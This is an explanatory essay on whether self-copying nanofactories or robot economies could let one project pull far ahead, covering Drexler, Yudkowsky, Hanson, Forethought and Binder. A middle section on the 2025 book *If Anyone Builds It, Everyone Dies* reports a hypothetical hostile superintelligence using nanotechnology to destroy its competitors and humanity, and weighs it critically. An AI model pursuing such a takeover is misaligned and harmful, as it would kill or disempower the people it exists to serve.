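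These are all calculations. According to its abstract, Drexler's *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), the thesis behind *Nanosystems*, develops analytical tools for designing and modelling such machines and applies them to computers and factories. Drexler called this kind of work exploratory engineering, the study of what known physics allows, regardless of what people later choose to build. Hanson, who quotes Drexler's account of it on Overcoming Bias, has doubts about the timing but considers *Nanosystems* Drexler's best book. A sound calculation of this kind can show that a machine would work once built, but not how long it would take to develop.

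Drexler moved further away from loose replicators over time. In 2004 he and Phoenix published "Safe exponential manufacturing", which stressed the advantages of desktop nanofactories over microscopic machines that copy themselves. A desktop nanofactory would still need suppliers for its chemicals and electricity. Even the free-standing replicator that Drexler designed around the same time as the factory could copy itself only when supplied with fuel and raw materials. To be self-sufficient, a project would also need machines that collected energy and turned air, soil or rock into the right molecules.

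### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky made his case in "Total Nano Domination", a November 2008 post that begins with computers. Engineers constantly use computers to design better computers, yet no company or country has turned a lead in computing into control of the world. He asked whether the same would be true of nanotechnology, or whether a small group with an early advantage could get far ahead of everyone else.

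Yudkowsky treated nanotechnology differently from, say, cars because of the parts. A carmaker that wanted to copy its own plant would need thousands of precise components from other firms. The components for a machine that builds from atoms are everywhere and already identical, and Yudkowsky compared them to an unlimited stock of perfectly machined spare parts. If the machine can also make solar cells, its owner can do without an electricity company. Engelbart, by contrast, had to buy chips and power. To replace those suppliers, he would have needed a fab as good as Intel's and a power station as cheap as the utility's.

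Trade also limits how far a project's improvements can build on each other. A software company may write a better chip-design program, but its chip supplier will probably sell the resulting chips to the company's rivals too. While others produce its chips and electricity, the company can't improve the chips or make the electricity cheaper itself. Yudkowsky concluded that a project can compound improvements without sharing the gains only in the work it does itself.

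He borrowed a number from nuclear physics to express this. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. For a project, *k* is the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. If *k* is below 1, the chain dies out after 1/(1 − *k*) improvements, counting the first. If *k* stays above 1, the chain keeps growing.

Suppose each improvement leads to 1.5 others somewhere in the economy, but only 40% of those are in things the project makes itself. The project's private *k* is then 0.6, and one improvement leads to a total of 2.5, counting itself. If a nanofactory raised that share to 80%, *k* would be 1.2 and the chain would keep going. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured *k* for a real project, but they show why absorbing suppliers could matter a great deal even if the project's researchers became no smarter. Yudkowsky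 himself doubted that Engelbart could have kept *k* above 1 even if he had produced his own chips and power.

To illustrate the danger, Yudkowsky imagined sending machines back in time. Someone who received a modern computer in 1950, even the Soviet Union, probably couldn't take over the world with it, because making more computers takes a worldwide chip industry. Someone who received a future nanofactory, with designs for fusion generators and surveillance bacteria, might well succeed. But some of that difference in power comes from the designs rather than the machine, since the nanofactory arrives with a library of them, while the computer carries software but no written record of later science.

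### What a short lead would be worth

Yudkowsky pictured a hundred groups racing to build self-copying machines, with one of them succeeding a week before the others. How much that week is worth depends on how fast the machines multiply. If all the groups start from the same size and grow at the same rate, the leader's advantage in machines is

advantage = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

| Time to double | Lead of one day | Lead of one week | Lead of 30 days |
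|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 17 million times | beyond physical limits | beyond physical limits |
| 1 day | 2 times | 128 times | 1 billion times |
| 1 week | 1.1 times | 2 times | 20 times |
| 30 days | 1.02 times | 1.2 times | 2 times |

Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every month fits the bottom row, where a week's lead gives a project less than a fifth more machines. With Drexler's hourly copying, the same lead would be decisive. Much of the disagreement about whether one project could pull far ahead is about which row is realistic.

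The top row also overstates the leader's advantage. Seventeen million one-kilogram nanofactories would be an overwhelming lead over a rival who had one, but together they would weigh only 17,000 tonnes, which is tiny beside the world's existing industry. Power would run short soon afterwards. Freitas assumes that a self-copying machine needs about 100 megajoules to turn living matter into a kilogram of itself. At that rate, a one-kilogram machine that copied itself every hour would draw about 28 kilowatts, and 17 million of them would draw about 470 gigawatts, as much as nearly 8,000 chip fabs of 60 megawatts each. Even solar panels that captured all the visible light of a cloudless noon would have to cover more than 1,100 square kilometres to supply that. A machine fed with energy-rich chemicals would need much less power, but its owner would have to buy or make the chemicals. So a factory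 that makes solar cells could do without a utility, but it would need so much land that its neighbours would notice.

Yudkowsky took his figure for speed from Freitas, who he said had calculated that some self-copying robots could spread through the Earth in two days. Freitas's 2000 paper gives a wide range of times, depending on what limits the machines. It considers robots that eat living matter and turn its carbon into more robots. Starting from one machine of 70 million atoms that copies itself every 100 seconds, unlimited growth would use up the biosphere in about 7,600 seconds, or two hours. But the machines would also have to travel, and if they drifted on the wind at ten metres per second from one release site, they would need about 30 days to cover the planet. With 10,000 evenly spaced sites, which somebody would have to set up, it would take six hours.

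Heat is a tighter limit for anyone who wants to avoid attention. Freitas calculates that robots working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need around 20 months to finish. Faster robots would run hotter, and people would detect them sooner. He concludes that people could detect the robots early and defend against them in every scenario he examined, if somebody was watching and had prepared a defence.

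He also qualifies the idea that nanorobots could find the atoms they need everywhere, since those atoms may not be present in the right proportions. The nanorobot designs he reviewed contain 4% to 8% sulphur by weight, compared with about 0.2% in the human body and 0.05% in the Earth's crust. Waiting to collect enough sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower, though careful design might get round shortages of some elements. Ordinary rock also contains almost no usable energy.

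### Designs, weapons and debugging

Soon after telling this story, Yudkowsky wrote that a week's monopoly on self-copying machines would not amount to world control, because the owner would still need weapons, surveillance or some other means to govern. Someone would have to design these before the machines could build them. Self-copying would also probably arrive gradually, as machines made more and more of their own parts, so rivals could stay close behind. Meanwhile, nuclear missiles would deter a country that had only crude nanotechnology.

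Debugging was his other reason for caution. He found the assumptions in *Nanosystems* properly conservative except on this point. As he read it, Drexler assumed that any broken component would fail visibly, immediately and without side effects. That is a large assumption for a machine with so many parts. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, and Freitas and Merkle write that Drexler's mature systems would achieve an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵. If every atom took one operation, each kilogram would still contain about 50 billion mistakes. The factory would have to find the ones that mattered or work in spite of them. Yudkowsky compared the problem to software. Programmers have complete control over every bit in a computer, yet it takes an international industry of millions of them to make computers do what people want.

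Given this concession, a nanofactory would replace a project's suppliers of goods, but the project would still need designs, which now come from engineers all over the world. A human company with a nanofactory would therefore still depend heavily on outsiders, but an AI in the middle of an intelligence explosion might not, because it would be getting better at design. The Foresight Institute expects AI and nanotechnology to speed each other up, since automated engineering could design products for nanofactories thousands of times faster than human teams, and nanofactories could make far cheaper and more powerful computers. Hanson's objection that free manufacturing still leaves the cost of design is much weaker against an AI than against a person with a nanofactory at home.

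Yudkowsky then asked what would happen if nanotechnology arrived slowly after all and many countries shared it. News of a 50% better battery could change the military balance within minutes, because everyone could rebuild their weapons immediately. Today, somebody has to build a plant before a laboratory result can be put to use, and many results never get that far.

His sharper example involved uploads, which are computer simulations of particular human brains. Suppose one team gets research-capable uploads a day before its rivals, and nanotechnology has already made computers fast enough to run them at 10,000 times human speed. The uploads would do about a year's work in an hour. If they used that work to reach 100,000 times human speed, they would do more than ten years' work in the next hour. But if uploads came before nanofactories, they might run at a hundredth of human speed and give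 their owners no special advantage.

So the argument needs a short lead near the end, when production and research are so fast that a day or an hour matters. That is a weaker assumption than nanotechnology appearing suddenly, but it also requires that the leader keep the decisive improvement private and that rivals be unable to interfere before the leader benefits from it. Yudkowsky also granted that a 50% advantage would not grow much if each group got most of its research from outside. Hanson expected groups to do so, which means the two could still disagree about whether groups would share ideas, even in a world where nanofactories were shared.

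Yudkowsky used the story to argue that races become less stable as competitors take over more of their own supply chains. He didn't think any of it would happen, because he expected somebody to use such powerful computers to produce a dangerous AI by brute force first.

### The 2025 version

In his post "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky described "diamondoid bacteria" that replicate on solar power, and he called this scenario a lower bound on what a hostile AI could do, according to the critical essay *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*. In 2025, he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that an AI much more capable than people would kill everyone. Most of their argument about nanotechnology is in the book's online supplement, under the title *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*.

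The supplement starts with algae, which are solar-powered factories a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double their numbers in less than a day. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as a minimum for what engineers could achieve, because evolution has to work through small changes that each help on their own. If a useful feature needs five genes, and each is present in a tenth of the population, only one organism in 100,000 will have all five, so evolution has almost no chance to favour the combination. An engineer can make all five changes at once. Evolution also favoured proteins, which fold under weak forces and are easy to alter in small steps, over materials with dense, strong bonds like those in diamond.

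To show how far engineered devices might outperform biology, they use Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell, a tiny pressure tank made of diamond or corundum. He calculated that it could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as natural cells of the same volume. They accept that his design might well fail, but they expect some design to do far better than the natural cell. This is reasonable as a general expectation about engineering, but it gives much less support to the idea of a universal factory, which would have to make a huge range of products.

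According to the supplement, technology of the kind described in *Nanosystems* would allow tiny factories that double every hour using sunlight and air. Drexler's hourly figure, as Freitas and Merkle report it, is for a one-kilogram machine with a ready supply of organic molecules. Applying it to tiny machines that gather their own energy and raw materials requires a further assumption, though the energy needed doesn't obviously rule it out. A layer of diamond one thousandth of a millimetre thick weighs about 3.5 grams per square metre. If construction takes 100 megajoules per kilogram, a machine that thin would need between fifteen minutes and an hour of full sunlight to collect enough energy for a copy, assuming it wasted none of the light. Real machines would waste some, and they would also have to extract carbon from air, which contains very little of it.

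Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a calculation by Freitas that machines living on sunlight and air could black out the sky in less than three days. In the separate 20-month scenario, the machines eat living matter and work slowly to limit the warming. According to the supplement, Freitas regarded his numbers at the time as an upper bound on the speed. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from estimates like these that an AI with a lead of "mere months" could destroy all its competitors, human or artificial.

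In 2008 Yudkowsky stressed how much design work would remain after manufacturing was solved. The 2025 answer is that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could do that work very quickly. According to the 2025 argument, machines running on existing hardware could reason at least 10,000 times faster than people, and inventing nanotechnology is mostly a matter of thinking, with only a modest need for experiments. The timetable depends almost entirely on that judgement, which is presented as a best guess.

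They also say that the guess "isn't critical" to the book. They deliberately left any general ability to build with atomic precision out of their takeover story, because they believe a superintelligence could win without an overwhelming technological advantage. In *One Extinction Scenario*, another page of the supplement, they add that the story is not a prediction and that many paths lead to the same outcome. A reviewer in Lawfare was not persuaded, and listed whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions the book leaves open.

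Refuting the case for nanofactories would therefore not refute the book's argument. But without a nanofactory, the AI would still depend on mines, fabs and power stations after winning, and it would need something to run them once people were gone.

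## The case that ordinary robots could rebuild the supply chain

An AI that staffed today's mines, fabs and power stations with ordinary robots would not need a new way of making things. If the robots could also build more robots, and the factories and tools they use, without human labour, physical production might grow at an accelerating rate, which is called an industrial explosion.

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes how ordinary robots might rebuild the supply chain. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote it, call it a rough research note that they published to get feedback. In their account, a large set of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until together they could reproduce the whole set. They don't expect individual robots to copy themselves.

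### Three stages

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. A worker might wear a phone whose camera and microphone let an AI follow the job and give advice in real time. AI could also redesign a whole factory's routines and coordinate many people on a complicated project. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, and the version of *The Industrial Explosion* posted on LessWrong gives a timeframe of a few years. The estimate multiplies three rough figures: 2 for bringing ordinary workers close to the level of the best, 3 for running ordinary firms as well as the top firms, and 2 for office workers who take manual jobs after AI replaces them.

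Tenfold is probably too high. The best firms do well partly because they have better workers, so multiplying 2 by 3 counts some of the same advantage twice. Office workers could double the manual workforce only in countries with about as many office workers as manual workers, and most of the world doesn't have that many. But the later stages don't depend much on this figure, since growth from better management stops once people are working as efficiently as they can.

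In the second stage, robots would gradually take over the physical work, with people keeping the tasks where they still had an advantage. Many early robots might be humanoid because existing equipment fits human bodies, but engineers would later drop that constraint. Once machines did everything, including building more machines, labour and capital would grow together, as in the AK model Hanson used.

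The third stage is nanotechnology, which Forethought expects designers to reach by making machines smaller and faster until they approach the limits of physics. The estimates for robot factories don't depend on nanotechnology being feasible.

### Why physical growth would start later

Forethought expects AI to start improving AI before robots can build robots. AI research involves a narrower range of tasks than physical work does, and it happens entirely on computers. It also produces documents and recordings that an AI can learn from, whereas data on physical work is expensive to collect.

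Hanson expected the opposite order, with machines taking over people's jobs before they could design better machines. Recent progress fits Forethought's order better. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, while robots have got as far as folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes.

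Physical growth would also be slower at first. Forethought estimates that computing power per dollar doubles about every two years and that AI algorithms become twice as efficient every year or less. Robots take perhaps one to four years to become twice as cost-effective. A company that trains a powerful AI can run millions of copies almost immediately, but one with a perfect robot design would need years to build millions of robots. Building a complex factory also takes longer than training an AI system.

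### How soon the first doubling could come

The doubling times here are for robots and the other machines they work with. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years, but people built those robots. Forethought gives two estimates of the doubling time for robots that build more robots.

One estimate compares the capital in American manufacturing with the value it adds each year, which is roughly sales minus the cost of bought-in parts and materials:

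years to reproduce the capital ≈ value of capital ÷ value added per year = 5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1.

Forethought's figures are for 2022 and come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the U.S. agency that compiles the national accounts. The note lists them in billions of dollars, but the unit must be trillions, because SK hynix alone took in far more than $2.6 billion in a single quarter. The note's summary table also inverts the ratio, though the text uses it correctly.

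Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out the cost of labour, which is very roughly half the cost of producing new capital. But automated factories could run day and night, and AI management might shorten the doubling time by a factor of 2 to 4. After adjusting for these factors, Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year or less. The management factor is the weakest step, because it is a scaled-down version of the gains from better workers and firms in the tenfold estimate.

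The other estimate assumes that capable humanoid robots suddenly become available tomorrow. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, under expert AI control, do twice as much in each hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

If owners could reinvest the income continuously, the number of robots would double before a robot had repaid its cost, because the new robots would start earning before the five months were up. The doubling time would be 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) times the repayment time, or about three and a half months. The same correction would cut the manufacturing estimate from 2.1 years to about 1.4. Wear and building delays lengthen both figures.

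The price of a robot also covers only a small part of the factory that made it. A manufacturer that spreads the cost of a factory over ten years charges a tenth of it to each year's output. If the number of robots doubled every year, the manufacturer would have to recover the cost in about one year, and the factory's share of each robot's cost would be ten times higher, or five times higher with a two-year doubling time. If factory costs made up half of the $100,000 price, a robot would need about 19 months to pay for itself and its share of new factories. If they made up the whole price, it would need about two years.

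Doubling every five months would also require finishing factories in weeks instead of a year or two, so Forethought lengthens its estimate to one to two years. It then halves this, assuming that about half the cost of a robot pays for human thinking that AI could do almost for free. The result is again about a year or less, though Forethought trusts this method less than the comparison of capital and value added. The note's main text says the first doubling would take on the order of a year, but its appendix concludes that it would take a few years.

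Both methods use prices from an economy that relies on human workers. A robot's work is worth $240,000 a year only at current wages, which would fall if robots became abundant. The robots could still build just as much, so it makes more sense to count the steel, power and machinery that production requires.

### Counting the whole supply chain

Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, does this with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. He combines them with figures on the equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. For each kind of good, in an economy that reinvests everything,

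output = amount used up in making other goods + amount that replaces worn-out capital + amount added as new capital.

Suppose an economy has a single industry, in which each dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of goods and needs a dollar of capital, 10 cents of which wears out each year. That leaves 50 cents to add to the capital, so the economy grows by 50% a year and doubles in about 17 months. Binder does the same calculation for 398 American industries, using a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest growth rate they can all sustain together.

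The table adds his assumptions one at a time. Factories run around the clock, except for maintenance, and use 2017 production methods.

| Assumption added | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Machines do all work, at no cost | 10 months |
| Robots cost $30,000 each, and AI workers need chips and data centres | 11 months |
| Mining gets harder and fossil fuels become more expensive | 12 months |
| New buildings take an average of six months to come into use, and equipment one month | 14 months |
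| People consume part of the output | 26 months |

Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the 11 months would only become about 18. Consumption matters much more than these costs, and it depends on what people or AIs choose to do. The last row of Binder's table uses a standard economic model of how much people save, but he expects competition between countries and companies to push investment higher than that model predicts.

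Binder's results agree with Forethought's, but they aren't fully independent, since Forethought credits him and a colleague with suggesting the comparison of capital and value added. The agreement still shows that including mines, power stations and builders doesn't overturn the result of the simpler calculation.

These growth rates are for an economy that already produces goods in the right proportions, which today's economy doesn't. Machinery is about 1% of American output, and Binder finds it would have to be about 17% for the fastest growth. Construction would have to rise from under 5% to nearly 20%. When Binder models the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and then two more to double again. The number of robots goes from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. Physical goods become more expensive at first, because investors outbid everyone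 else for machinery and builders.

Production methods could also change without new inventions. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers removing offices and other things that exist only for human workers, bringing ordinary plants closer to the best ones, and replacing durable machines with cheaper ones that wear out sooner. A machine that lasts thirty years is a poor investment if the economy doubles every year, because for most of its life it is a negligible part of a much larger stock. Older methods also become attractive when robot labour is cheap and machinery is scarce. A steel mill from 1947, for example, used more workers and less machinery than a modern one. With these changes, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

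All of this assumes that machines can do every job production needs. A person who reposted a podcast interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) commented on the Effective Altruism Forum that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is.

### How growth could accelerate

Manufacturers usually get better at making something as they make more of it. Forethought argues that if robots became twice as easy to make, their growth rate would double. It estimates that this would happen after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

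Take a middle case in which the first doubling takes one year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the next three take three months each. Nine doublings therefore take

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 5.25 years,

and leave 512 times as many robots. If the growth rate doubled after every single doubling, the same increase would take about two years. If it doubled after every five, it would take seven. Without any acceleration it would take nine.

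In the middle case, each round of growth takes half as long as the one before, so the total time approaches six years (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on). The number of robots would then become infinite, so the assumptions must fail before that point. Energy and materials run out, learning slows as designs approach physical limits, and some steps take a minimum amount of time however cheap the machines become.

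Forethought considers energy the ultimate limit. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoid robots that are as efficient as humans. That is about a billion times the number built by the time the note came out. Extending the learning curves that far gives a final doubling time of a few days if learning is slow, a few hours in the middle case, and less than a second if learning is fast. The last figure is absurd, which shows that the curves are of little use for predictions after a billionfold increase.

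The learning rates also come from other industries, because nobody has trustworthy data for robots. In the studies Forethought uses, costs halve after one to ten doublings of production for chemicals, one to two and a half for hardware, and two to ten for energy. The figure for the whole economy is three doublings, but of research spending rather than production. Applying it to robots assumes that spending on robot research doubles whenever the number of robots does.

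In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd assumes that each doubling of production cuts costs by 20%. At that rate, costs halve after about 3.1 doublings, very close to the middle case. But he also gives a range of 5% to 40% for other industries. At 5%, costs would take more than thirteen doublings to halve, and growth would hardly accelerate over the first nine. Other things must get cheaper too. If power stations or chip plants improve more slowly than robots and nothing can replace them, they will hold back everything else.

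### Building time

A new factory is no use until somebody finishes it, and this matters more as growth speeds up. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows why with a simple model. If an economy's capital would grow at rate *A* without any delay, and new capital takes *τ* years to come into use, the actual growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *A* × e^(−*gτ*).

Capital that comes into use today was paid for *τ* years ago, when the economy was e^(−*gτ*) times its present size. The table shows the resulting doubling times.

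| Delay before new capital is useful | Doubling time, *A* = 1 per year | Doubling time, *A* = 4 per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 2 months |
| One year | 15 months | 7 months |
| Five years | 31 months | 19 months |

Without construction delays, making capital four times as productive cuts the doubling time to a quarter. With a one-year delay, the doubling time falls only to about half. Learning curves that lower costs will therefore speed up growth less than calculated above, unless they also shorten construction times. The bottom row uses TechInsights' figure for bringing a chip plant from concept to volume production. Most things are quicker to build than a chip plant. Spending is also spread over the construction period, so the effective delay is roughly half the construction time. Binder cites Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which took 168 days to build. He thinks robot crews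 could finish typical factories in three to six months, but nobody has shown that a chip plant could be built that quickly.

### What living things suggest about the top speed

To estimate how fast robots could eventually multiply, Forethought looks at how fast organisms reproduce. Some bacteria double within hours but may be too simple to build complicated machines. At 29°C, fruit flies grow from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could therefore become 202 adults in eight days, doubling roughly once a day. Rats can double in about six weeks. Forethought concludes that robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

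Flies show that something with a brain can copy itself within days, but they start from food that other organisms have already made. Robots would have to obtain metals from ore and make their own chips. Forethought points out that flies also can't follow instructions, since there is no code for programming them. But the speed at which flies reproduce isn't a firm limit on how fast robots could copy themselves, because evolution didn't select for the fastest possible manufacturing system.

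Energy gives a more direct estimate. A solar panel has to collect at least as much energy as it takes to make another panel. In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that with today's technology, the power system of an all-electric solar economy would take about 1.6 years to produce the energy and goods required to replace itself. Binder then designs a system with very thin panels that last only a year, assuming cheap robot labour and decades of engineering progress. Including the factories and typical delays, this system could double in between ten days and a month.

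This applies only to power. Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up, but he says that robots, vehicles and chips need longer supply chains and might be slower. Algae double in hours, but he rejects them as a model for the whole economy because they can't generate electricity, hold a large structure together or send energy over long distances. Physics therefore gives some support for a doubling time of weeks for energy, but much less for the machines that would use it.

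### Materials, chips and permits

Raw materials look like an obstacle to an economy that doubles every year. Forethought replies that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people used materials more efficiently, found substitutes or improved their mines. But an industrial explosion would leave only months to find a substitute, compared with decades in an economy growing at 3% a year, which takes about 23 years to double.

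Binder's better reply is that mining is such a small part of the economy that it can become much more expensive without slowing growth much. He estimates that over the economy's first several doublings, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would come to need two to three times as much equipment per tonne. This and similar increases for other metals would reduce a growth rate of 79% a year by about two percentage points.

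Oil is a bigger problem, since building an economy four times larger with present methods would use up most of the reserves. Switching to solar power with four hours of battery storage would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to about 18, and switching to nuclear would lengthen it to about 17. When a reader objected that four hours of storage isn't enough for reliable power, Binder agreed, so the solar figure is probably too optimistic.

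Chips are harder to dismiss as a bottleneck. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader argued that advanced chip production might be the main obstacle to doubling the economy every year. Binder replied that chips would be a small part of the capital required, and that the industry could make up for long lead times by expanding more. He added that he hadn't studied the question in detail, and that his tables might obscure a chip bottleneck by grouping chipmaking into a larger industry.

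Input-output tables have a serious gap. They record spending by broad industry, so they don't distinguish an ASML lithography machine from machinery that many firms can make, or Spruce Pine quartz from ordinary minerals. A shortage of a cheap input can still stop production if nothing can replace it. One reader suggested that manufacturers could make more of the older kinds of chips, which don't need extreme ultraviolet light, even if the most advanced ones remained scarce. This would work if robots and the AIs that control them could run well enough on the older chips.

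Some tasks might also resist automation. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone doing the other nineteen could switch to that one. This is the fixed-proportions formula from Hanson's argument, with 95% of the work becoming free. Binder's argument assumes that the people who switch can learn the remaining task. Millions of former shop assistants wouldn't help much if that task were tuning a lithography machine and only a few thousand people knew how to do it.

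Governments could also slow the expansion. Binder's calculations for faster production assume that AI removes all the time now spent on permits and regulation. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* says that Waymo, the self-driving car company, basically has working technology but will still need years to expand, because it has to build vehicles and get regulators' approval. Binder replies that if one state or country refuses the robots, its neighbours will take the investment. He also considers a few years of delay a "rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when AI will be capable enough. But a few years could decide whether one project can get ahead of the others.

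### How quickly factories could turn out robots

Before robots can build robots in large numbers, people have to build the first few million. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most of the robots were for research and marketing. Production of robotic arms, a more mature product, was doubling only every eight years.

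Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if, at the end of 2027, robots suddenly became useful enough to create enormous demand. Companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, which takes six to nine months in China when everything goes well and two years or more in most Western countries. Western companies could instead convert a car plant in six to ten months. The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Even if every suitable reducer went into a humanoid, the world makes only enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think strong demand could increase the supply 10 to 30 times.

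One forecast is that the world could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. Making ten million a year would require about 20 times the factory space of Tesla's Texas plant, with 40,000 people to build it and 40,000 to 120,000 to run it. These estimates assume that human engineers and managers are in charge, and they leave out robots building robots, which would speed up production after the first few waves.

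Todd's *Once robots can do physical jobs* gives a far higher estimate, suggesting that converted car factories might make a billion robots a year in under five years. Starting from his figure of about 10,000 a year for current production, this would take almost 17 doublings, or one every three and a half months. The fastest expansion that Denain and Rivière list is American synthetic rubber in the Second World War, which doubled about every five and a half months. Robot production would therefore have to grow faster than it did in a wartime emergency programme, and for much longer. A commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up?* guessed that reaching a billion a year would take only about a year after superintelligence arrives. That depends almost entirely on how much a superintelligence could speed up the building of factories, which we can't learn from the historical cases.

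### Who could pull ahead

A lead would be worth much less in a robot economy than in one where nanofactories copy themselves every hour. If production doubles every year, a one-week lead gives only about 1.3% more machines. Binder notes, when discussing military power, that a two-year lead gives four times as many.

A single company would also start small. If it controlled a thousandth of the world's production, it would need about ten doublings to match everyone else, even if their production didn't grow. That would take ten years at a steady one doubling a year, or a little over five with the acceleration in the middle case. Meanwhile, it would have to compete with every other investor to buy machine tools, chips and power. Robots could therefore end production's need for human workers while leaving each project dependent on the rest of the economy. That outcome is closer to the future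 Hanson expected than to the one Yudkowsky feared.

A large country, by contrast, already has many of the industries it would need. Forethought warns that if the explosion is fast, a country that leads in AI and robotics could gain a decisive economic and military advantage. In Forethought's later podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss whether such a country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. They argue that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology. They also consider whether an authoritarian government could achieve industrial dominance even if it lost the race to build advanced AI.

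The thirty years presumably reflect how fast technology has advanced. In an economy that doubles every year, a rival with half the output is only a year behind in production, so the leader would have to use its advantage quickly or keep growing faster than the rival. The leader would also need chips to get started, and unless it already made its own advanced memory and lithography machines, the countries that make them could slow it down by refusing to sell.

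## How complete self-manufacture must be

If a project could make everything except chips, the shortage would slow it by an amount that depends on how many chips each new factory needs and how quickly more arrive. A system can make nearly all of its own parts and still be unable to multiply for long.

### Building from instructions

People once argued that no machine could copy itself, because it would need a description of itself. The description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever. The mathematician John von Neumann found a way round this after the Second World War. His scheme has three main components:

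- a constructor, which builds whatever its instructions describe;
- a copier, which duplicates instructions without following them;
- the instructions, which describe the constructor and the copier.

The constructor follows the instructions to build a second constructor and a second copier. The copier then duplicates the instructions for the new machine. The instructions don't have to describe themselves because the machine first follows them and then copies them, much as cells do with DNA.

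NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study, recounts von Neumann's informal picture of a physical self-replicating machine. The machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks one up, checks it against the instructions and throws it back if it is the wrong kind. The parts are supplied ready-made, so this picture leaves out most of the work of manufacturing. As an extreme case, the NASA team imagined a robot that copied itself by inserting a fuse into an otherwise complete second robot.

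*Mechanical Self-replication* (2024) describes a theoretical design for machines that copy themselves from much simpler parts, small blocks that they sort and join. The machines need at least 2,280 blocks, but the tape that holds their instructions needs about 73,000, or 32 for every block of machinery. Electronic memory is far more compact. Freitas and Zachary (1981) estimated that describing a self-copying factory on the Moon would take about 272 billion bits. That is 34 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone, but a system that stores its instructions electronically has to make or buy memory chips.

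### Measuring closure

Closure is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that a self-copying system supplies itself. Each of these raises a separate question:

- Materials: can the system extract every chemical element it contains from its surroundings?
- Parts: can it make and assemble every component?
- Energy: can it generate enough power, in the right form?
- Information: can it control the whole process without outside help?

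The system also has to make enough of each thing, and make it fast enough. A system with complete closure still takes in sunlight and rock, but it collects them itself.

Closure is easiest to measure by weight, but weight can be misleading. One design for a factory in space, which the National Space Society describes on its website, would take 143,000 tons of material from the Moon and only 4,900 tons from Earth, about 3% of the total. Most of the cargo from Earth is components for microwave transmitters and power converters, which are too difficult to make in space. It also includes 21 tons of dopants, the traces of other elements that make silicon work in electronic devices. Dopants are about one part in 7,000 of the factory's inputs, but its 27,000 tons of silicon could not be made into working solar cells without them.

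A factory can also make most of a machine by weight while carrying out few of the production steps. For example, a hypothetical robot has 99 kilograms of metal parts, which take 200 steps to make, and one kilogram of electronics, which takes 1,000. A factory that makes only the metal parts produces 99% of the robot by weight but carries out 17% of the steps.

Filling one gap can open others. A factory that starts making its own ball bearings needs a machine to make them, and that machine has parts too. NASA expresses this as the average number of new parts that a factory must add to be able to make each part it already has. If the average, *r*, is below 1, the list eventually ends:

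total parts = original parts ÷ (1 − *r*).

A design with 1,000 parts would grow to 2,000 if *r* were 0.5, and to 100,000 if *r* were 0.99. If *r* were 1 or more, the list of parts would never end. The arithmetic is the same as for Yudkowsky's *k*, except that here a lower number is better. We know the list does end, because the world's people and machines together make every machine in use. But the NASA team did not know how small a complete set of machines could be. Adding a chip plant to a factory reduces its imports but leaves a much larger factory to copy.

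### How imports limit growth

Suppose each copy of a factory weighs *M* tonnes, a share *m* of that weight has to come from outside, and *J* tonnes of imported parts arrive each year. Each copy uses up *mM* tonnes of imports, so

new copies per year ≤ *J* ÷ (*mM*).

If a factory weighs 100 tonnes and 10% of that must be imported, each copy needs 10 tonnes of imports, so a supply of 50 tonnes a year allows five new factories a year. If only 1% must be imported, each copy needs one tonne, and the same supply allows 50. Going from 90% to 99% self-made raises the limit tenfold, but in both cases the number of factories grows by a fixed amount each year, however many already exist.

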